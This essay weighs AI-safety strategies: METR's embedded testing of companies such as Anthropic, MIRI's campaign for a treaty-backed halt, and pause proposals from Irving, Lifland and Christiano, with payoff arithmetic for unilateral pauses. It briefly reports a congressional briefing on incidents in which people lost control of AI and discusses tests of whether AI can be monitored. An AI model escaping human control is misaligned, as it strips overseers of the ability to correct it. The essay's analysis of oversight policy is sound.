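However, a director normally cannot disclose an organisation's confidential information. If Christiano learned that OpenAI was neglecting a safeguard, he could press the company to fix it, but he could not freely publish the evidence. If he said nothing about an issue, the public also could not tell whether he thought OpenAI was handling it well or whether he had lost an argument that he was not free to describe. An embedded evaluator at least publishes a report and can note what the company removed from it.

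### Whether measurement speeds up the race

Some people accuse evaluators of speeding up the AI race. In 2026, someone who had made one of the tasks in METR's test suite argued that METR's best-known work, its chart of how models' time horizons have grown, probably increases the risk from AI. The critic looked at who was using the chart and found that the most widely read discussions of it put little emphasis on safety.

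In January, two partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia cited METR's measurements in an article that called the performance of AI agents the "one exponential curve to bet on". They expected agents to handle work that takes an expert a day by 2028 and a year by 2034. *The Atlantic* used METR's chart as evidence that investment in AI was not a bubble. According to *The New York Times*, optimists cited the chart to argue that AI as capable as people was close, while people worried about safety cited it as a sign of catastrophe.

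The critic argued that information like this helps AI companies and their investors more than the public. People who use AI every day already have a fair idea of what it can do, but investors want to know how fast it will improve. The critic also compared METR's chart to Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at regular intervals. Chip companies came to treat the law as a schedule and invested enough to keep up with it, because they expected their rivals to do the same. If AI companies treat the chart the same way, it could help cause the progress it measures.

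Somebody replied that METR first published the chart in March 2025, so it could not have affected models already released. They also argued that AI improves with more computing power and data, regardless of what people believe about the chart. The first point is correct but does not apply to later models. The second is incomplete because somebody has to pay for the computing power, and investors pay more readily when they expect rapid progress.

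METR's general defence is that it aims to inform the public and governments as well as companies. The critic accepted that governments learn from the chart and called this the best argument on the other side. The critic was unsure of the overall effect and objected to little of METR's other work. Tests of whether people can monitor an AI, for instance, encourage developers to build AI that is easier to monitor, whereas a chart of general ability shows only how fast AI is improving.

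The articles show that investors and journalists noticed the chart, but not that anyone invested more because of it. Sequoia's partners could have drawn similar conclusions from AI companies' sales or other test scores. Evidence from investors about what changed their minds would be much more convincing.

Anthropic removed details from METR's assessment because it thought they could help other developers go faster. Outsiders cannot tell whether it was right. If it was, making METR's work easier to check would sometimes also speed up the race between developers. Otherwise, the redactions weakened an important warning without any benefit.

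### What campaigners cannot see

MIRI has to base its case on what companies and evaluators publish, which can be out of date or incomplete. For twelve weeks after Anthropic published its August risk report, people without access could not know that the private version was less certain about the speed-up in AI research. This mattered especially to MIRI, because faster research would make its draft treaty harder to enforce.

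MIRI might not have learned more by being more diplomatic. Anthropic gave access to a small number of evaluators with experience of testing advanced models, and refused to share its evidence even with a parliamentary committee. MIRI's lack of access is a disadvantage, but it may be due as much to the kind of work MIRI does as to what it says in public.

MIRI's argument also depends less than an evaluator's does on evidence from inside AI companies. Its main claim is about what will happen if someone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, and no company has test results from a superintelligence. But campaigners also need to persuade politicians that the danger is close, and the companies hold much of the best evidence for that.

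### The research MIRI gave up

MIRI made research, the work it knew best, a lower priority. One commenter on its announcement predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would discourage other people from technical research. Another welcomed the change but wondered whether staff who had joined for their technical skill could become good at politics and public outreach.

The colleague at MIRI who objected to the new priorities wanted MIRI to keep a substantial research programme and hire more people to run experiments. They thought the most urgent questions included how regulators should use measurements of AI systems, and that MIRI could help answer them over the next year or two. They also thought technical arguments aimed at scientific advisers and regulators were scarcer than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. MIRI has not abandoned such research entirely, since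 its governance team had to do some for the draft treaty.

How much MIRI lost depends on what its research would have achieved. If MIRI's leaders were right that their main programme had largely failed, they gave up very little. Someone who shares Christiano's greater hopes for current methods should think MIRI gave up more, although its researchers might not have worked on those methods.

Testing also takes skilled people away from other work. Someone who recruits for METR argued that this effect was small, because only two or three of its employees had held full-time technical jobs in AI safety before they joined. Another person disagreed, saying they recognised about half of METR's staff as people who had been around the field for four to eight years. Both accounts could be right, since many of these people may have worked on safety projects without a full-time job in the field. They might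 have gone on to do other safety research if METR had not hired them.

### Whether candour makes MIRI more credible

MIRI stakes much of its reputation on predictions. In autumn 2023 it asked most of its researchers when they expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities across many subjects. The median answer was nine years, or 2032, and the average was 14.6 years, partly because one researcher said 52. If 2032 passes without such AI, politicians may be less willing to listen to MIRI. Its main claim does not depend on a date, but politicians who remember only that it predicted disaster are unlikely to make that distinction.

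MIRI's main claim is also hard to test. If someone built superintelligence and people remained safe, MIRI would be badly wrong, but if it is right, no one would survive to credit it. Until superintelligence is built, people can judge MIRI only by its arguments, its smaller predictions and how honest it seems.

Some of MIRI's sympathisers have worried about its tone. One thought Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *TIME* did not sound professional enough, and hoped he would speak more like Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, who had come across as grounded and reasonable on a podcast. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that studies how people respond to warnings about AI, measured the article's effect on readers, and someone from the group said the results were "actually pretty good". Both may have been right, since an article that embarrasses experts can still persuade the public.

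In 2022, Yudkowsky caused confusion with a mock strategy update for MIRI known as "Death with Dignity". A commenter who disliked it claimed that almost as many people distrusted MIRI's public statements as trusted them, but based this on votes on a single comment. Someone replied, also without a proper survey, that the post was needlessly confusing but not dishonest, and that even people who disagreed with MIRI usually found the organization candid.

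Critics also asked why MIRI published its views on internet forums and not in academic journals, where specialists would review them first. A defender replied that academic publishing takes ten to a hundred times as long as writing for the media, and that forum posts reach decision-makers surprisingly often. One critic pointed out that MIRI had held some of these views for decades, which left plenty of time for journals. The objection is fair. Peer review could have given officials who cannot judge MIRI's argument themselves another reason to take it seriously, even though it would not have settled whether superintelligence will kill everyone.

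MIRI argues that candour builds credibility, and it considers honesty a good default. A group that privately fears extinction but asks for modest rules may look dishonest if its private views come out, a problem MIRI does not have. MIRI has also admitted large mistakes, such as its founding assumption about intelligence and morality. Bourgon wrote that MIRI should drop any belief or strategy that turns out to be wrong.

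This is good evidence that MIRI believes its claims, but much weaker evidence that they are true. METR's staff, by contrast, have seen information that makes them better placed to be right about Anthropic, but because that information is redacted, they cannot show other people the basis for their conclusions.

### Officials who want smaller steps

A group that insists on a halt has less to offer an official writing a reporting rule or a testing standard. METR is much better placed to help. It advises the European AI Office and belongs to California's cybersecurity task force and to a consortium that NIST set up to support its AI safety institute. In September 2026 the House science committee held a briefing about incidents in which people had lost control of AI, and EconoTimes reports that the committee met representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR.

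MIRI was not on that list, but this does not show that the committee was avoiding it, since three of the four organisations listed had first-hand knowledge of the attack on Hugging Face. In general, it is hard to document how much influence MIRI has lost by campaigning for a halt, because officials rarely announce whom they have stopped inviting.

There is also some evidence that policymakers still listen to MIRI when it speaks frankly. Bourgon attended the Senate forum after Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* appeared, and recalled that senators and their staff listened and took notes. MIRI can also offer cautious officials its "off switch" as a first step.

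MIRI has accepted that it will lose some invitations, and it thinks losing access to an official who will consider only small measures matters little. But officials change their minds, and they may then turn first to advisers they already know. METR has spent years building those relationships. MIRI is relying on officials to remember its warnings.

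## Whether the two strategies help or hinder each other

The two strategies could help each other. Evaluators can find out what is happening inside an AI company but can't make anyone respond, and campaigners, who have to rely on other people's evidence, could use those findings to put pressure on a government. The strategies could also undermine each other, if testing makes the AI race look safe or if campaigning drives careful people out of the companies.

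### How each could help the other

Campaigners already use what testers know. Haggstrom quoted Barnes's warning in an argument for binding international agreements. A British parliamentary committee asked for METR's full report on Anthropic, which METR could not have written if it had refused to work with the company.

A campaign could in turn help with the step that Christiano considered weakest in 2023, getting somebody to act on a bad result. An official with an alarming report can restrict a company more easily if voters already want restrictions. Carlsmith treats judging risk and holding back as separate abilities, each worth much less without the other. A government that can't hold developers back can do little about a danger it has identified, and if it can't judge the risk, it won't know when to start or stop restricting them.

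A treaty would need testers too, though mostly for different work from what METR does now. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would spend most of their time tracing chips and checking training runs. But governments would lift the halt only after experts agreed that new alignment methods worked, so someone would have to test those methods.

Some people support both strategies. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, wants to pause AI research as soon as possible. Its response to Amodei's second essay, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), also supports his proposals for mandatory outside testing and for embedded evaluators at every leading company. Lifland agrees with Amodei that governments should be able to block a dangerous model. The science of risk assessment is so immature that officials would have to make disputed judgements, but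 Lifland prefers this to trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

### Evidence from other movements

Campaigners might also help testers just by asking for more. A group that wants audits may look moderate next to one that wants to ban superintelligence. Researchers call this a radical flank effect. The effect could also hurt testers, if the more extreme group discredits everyone who shares its cause.

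*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments, one about animal rights and one about climate change, with 2,772 participants in total. Participants read about a moderate group, which was always described in the same way, and some also read about a more radical group in the same movement. People supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical methods, such as destroying property, but not when it made radical demands. The radical methods made the moderate group seem less radical by comparison, so participants identified with it more.

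*Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) studied a real campaign, in which Just Stop Oil activists disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for several days in November 2022. In surveys of 1,415 people in Britain before and after the protests, support for Friends of the Earth, a more conventional environmental group, rose from about 50% to 53%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. But the study had no comparison group that the protests had not reached, so something else could have caused part of the change.

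These results apply poorly to AI. MIRI makes a radical demand but uses conventional methods such as books and talks, and in the experiments the effect depended on a group's methods rather than its demands. Both studies also measured public support, while METR mostly needs access from companies and trust from officials, who may react differently. And METR would benefit from the comparison with MIRI only if people saw the two as part of the same movement. Being seen that way could do METR more harm than good, since it wants a reputation for neutrality.

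### How each could get in the other's way

Cooperation with AI companies can suggest that the race is manageable. Amodei writes that AI's risks can never fall to zero, but that "with the right choices, we can make them very small", and outside evaluators are an important part of his plan. His company, Anthropic, also pursues a "race to the top", his term for setting an example of responsible conduct and using market pressure to make rivals copy it. He asks people who accept jobs there to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practices.

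Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this works but thinks it does too much harm, because Anthropic's competing at the front also encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence. He argues that Anthropic could set the same example from second place. The argument applies less directly to METR, which builds no models, but having an evaluator present does make Anthropic's example look more impressive.

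One person's decision can also send an unintended signal. When Christiano joined OpenAI's board, he wrote that this was "not an endorsement or criticism" of the company's safety practices in particular. According to Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026), OpenAI announced the appointment the day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. A reader could take the appointment as a sign that the danger was real or that OpenAI had it under control.

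Campaigning can hurt testers if it persuades sympathetic staff to leave an AI company. Evaluators depend on these staff to argue for access, explain the company's systems and press their managers to fix what the evaluators find. If most of them resign, their replacements may care less. However, Coxon's resignation drew far more attention than most safety researchers will ever get by staying.

Employees can also speak out without leaving. In September 2025 the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2025) read out an essay for people who had joined AI companies to make them safer but would prefer a ban. It urged them to say so publicly. They would then keep their access to the models and give campaigners credible allies, provided their employers tolerated it.

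Some people on the technical side worry about involving the public. Grace says they treat the public like "a kind of wild and crazy god one could awaken", and thinks they greatly overestimate the danger.

### "Against SURA"

These arguments intensified on 31 October 2026, when Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, published "Against SURA", short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Mowshowitz quotes Alexander's definition of SURA: companies that take alignment seriously must stop even if they expect others to keep racing; their employees, including those who work on alignment, should quit; and a country that takes alignment seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if its rivals do not.

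Alexander is not against a pause. In the earlier Astral Codex Ten dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an opponent keeps objecting that China would race ahead, and the supporter keeps explaining that both countries would stop training new models but could keep using their existing ones. In October he was objecting to people who answer the same worry about China by saying that America should stop anyway.

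He thinks a global pause will probably fail, so people should campaign for one but also prepare for the alternative, in which a few safety-minded companies try to stay ahead. As Vitalik Buterin (2026) summarises this fallback in *Contra Scott on SURA*, the careful companies race to widen their lead. Just before AI becomes dangerously capable, they pause together and put all their effort into making one system safe. They release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up.

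This plan needs careful companies with a lead and good staff. If they stop early, or their best people resign, the least careful developer may overtake them. According to Mowshowitz, Alexander thinks demanding such sacrifices could make a global pause less likely. The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) reported a similar argument from Anthropic, which wanted the industry to have a way to pause but warned that slowing down alone could reduce safety if less cautious developers carried on.

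How much this matters depends on how likely humanity is to survive without a halt. Someone who expects the careful companies to fail anyway has little reason to protect their lead. In the high-risk case of the earlier model, a campaign that made a halt one percentage point more likely would be worthwhile unless it reduced humanity's chance of survival without a halt by more than about 0.8 points. In the lower-risk case, a reduction of only 0.16 points would cancel the benefit.

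Mowshowitz thinks Alexander's strongest point is that a global pause is the best plan but probably won't happen, so a large share of humanity's chances rests on the fallback. Mowshowitz agrees that the world as a whole should prepare for both outcomes, but not that each person or group should therefore divide its effort the same way. Mowshowitz also doubts that the two aims conflict as often as Alexander claims, since most of the disputed actions help with both, though they help one more than the other. An extreme campaign that emptied every careful company could do harm. Mowshowitz expects a more reasonable one to help even without a global pause, but admits that the effect of a little more pressure is uncertain.

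Alexander's criticism largely does not apply to MIRI's main proposal, because the proposed treaty would bind both the United States and China. He was criticising people who want one side to stop without such an agreement.

### A pause that ends if nobody follows

Geoffrey Irving, who has served as chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, thought Alexander had attacked a weak version of the idea. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a better one. A leading company announces that it has stopped its largest training runs, and perhaps also smaller experiments meant to make models more capable. It decides what the pause covers based on its existing teams and projects, so it can start without negotiating a definition. Later it works with other companies and countries to make the definition stricter. It moves researchers to alignment and products instead of dismissing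 them. If the pause does not lead others to pause, the company resumes training.

This answers much of Alexander's objection, because the careful company survives and keeps its staff, though it would still lose some of its lead. Carlsmith's invented scores for two rival countries, which would work equally well for two companies, show why the right to resume matters so much.

If both sides rush, your expected score is 0.35. If you stop for good, you get 0.2 if your rival rushes and 0.675 if your rival also stops, so stopping makes sense only if your rival is more than about 32% likely to follow. If you can resume, and the delay reduces your chance of finishing first from 50% to 40%, a failed pause leaves you with 0.32. Pausing is then worth trying if your rival is more than about 8.5% likely to follow.

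A company could instead promise to pause once its rivals do. Irving does not think companies would necessarily find this easier than deciding to pause now, even though it seems safer because they give up nothing until their rivals agree. Companies would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals were doing and how those rivals would respond, and they seldom act on such evidence.

Anthropic's recent history supports him. The company and its evaluators could not determine whether research had doubled in speed, even with access to Anthropic's data. A company trying to verify a competitor's pause would know much less. Amodei has written, in a passage that Lifland quotes, that if Anthropic came to believe it was impossible to build AI safely, "we would stop". Nobody outside the company can check whether that condition has been met, and people inside it would have strong reasons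 to decide that it had not.

If each company let the same embedded evaluator see how it used its computers, its rivals could get clearer evidence of whether it had stopped, without learning its methods. METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between capability and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment. A campaign for a conditional pause could begin by asking Anthropic to restore it.

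Lifland proposes something similar on a national scale. The United States would pause AI research at once, to buy time and to show China it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland considers international agreement necessary because making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than America's lead over China.

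### Whether the careful companies deserve the lead

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, raises a different objection in *Contra Scott on SURA*. He compares Alexander's fallback plan with the views of an American entrepreneur who openly wants his own side to dominate. Buterin finds Alexander's plan far more thoughtful in tone, but argues that both rest on the belief that "we are the good guys" and should therefore get powerful AI first.

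Buterin uses one of Alexander's own essays to argue against him. In it, Alexander distinguished methods that work better for people who are right, such as careful argument, from methods that work equally well for anyone, such as violence. Buterin puts racing in the second group. If every company that considered itself the most responsible raced to get ahead, most of them would be wrong about deserving to win. He blames this on a shift among AI thinkers around San Francisco from wanting broad coalitions to relying on small ones. He says he has only medium confidence in any of these claims.

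Alexander replied that he favoured bargaining, in an answer that Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. His first choice is for everyone, including governments, to agree on a mutual pause, and his second is for the most safety-minded companies to arrange one among themselves. If both fail, he doesn't think the better side should surrender. As an analogy, he says that he hates war but would not ask Ukrainian soldiers to desert.

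In another of Pace's comparisons, drug cartels in Mexico are preparing to overthrow the government, and a second armed group plans to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. A government that had stopped the cartels would arrest the second group too. Pace also imagines one country racing to build enough nuclear weapons to threaten everyone with extinction, and a second country doing the same to stop it.

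Each set of comparisons assumes part of the answer. Ukraine does not endanger everyone by defending itself, so Alexander's example works only if a careful company is much less likely than its rivals to lose control of what it builds. Pace's examples work if that difference in risk is small. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how hard alignment is and how much a careful developer can do about it, which also divides Christiano from MIRI.

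### What still separates Christiano's pause from a halt

Christiano made his own call for a pause in November 2026, while serving on the OpenAI Foundation's board but not speaking for OpenAI. Constantin quotes him on AI companies' work to improve their algorithms: "I think they should stop that right now."

He starts from the need to slow down later, and argues that the threat of theft could make doing so too risky. He also told Patel that companies' methods for assessing risk were probably not mature enough to show when things were starting to go wrong. Better evaluations would help a company recognise a dangerous moment, and better security would let it stop there.

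| Proposal | What stops | When it ends | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving | One company's largest training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability research | If others do not follow | The company |
| Lifland | AI research and development | If talks with China fail, or when a negotiated slowdown replaces it | Governments, once they reach a deal |
| Christiano | Progress on algorithms | When companies can protect their models and research secrets | The companies |
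| MIRI | Progress towards superintelligence, including large training runs and research on better training methods | When people know how to build it safely, perhaps after decades | Governments that join the treaty, by force if necessary |

Patel's summary of Christiano's condition mentions only security, but Mowshowitz understood Christiano to want a pause until both security and alignment were ready. If Mowshowitz is right, the pause could last much longer and would come closer to MIRI's in purpose. It would still depend on companies restraining themselves, which MIRI does not expect them to do.

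Christiano has good reason to concentrate on algorithms. Lifland estimates that delaying a large training run by six weeks, while other research continued, would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days. A waiting period, during which a company may not use a new model to improve its successors, works better in the group's model. Amodei has committed Anthropic to trying a wait of 14 days. In the model, a wait of that length throughout the acceleration would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. These forecasts are uncertain, but they suggest that a company could announce an impressive pause in training and hardly slow down.

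Some people who take the danger seriously don't want to stop now. Erdil argued in his discussion with Kokotajlo that it was too early, and Patel headed the episode with the worry that if developers pause now, "people still won't understand what's at stake". Erdil and Kokotajlo did agree that America should stop antagonising China if it may need a treaty later. Christiano's plan could make that harder because it is partly meant to keep American technology out of Chinese hands, though good security would also stop criminals and other governments from stealing it.

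Others avoid the word "pause". Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks it would be a blunder to stop AI progress and resume it later from a worse position. He prefers "pacing", which means choosing how fast AI develops and slowing down when institutions cannot keep up. But he admits that nobody yet knows what this would involve in practice. Politicians and company leaders can therefore support pacing while disagreeing about which research to slow, how much to slow it and who should check.

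Campaigners and Christiano could work together for some time. Companies whose models were secure against theft would find it easier to obey a treaty, since they would have less reason to fear that a thief would continue the work after they stopped. The alliance would be harder to maintain once security was good enough. If security is Christiano's only condition, the companies could then go back to improving their algorithms, while MIRI would want them to stay stopped.
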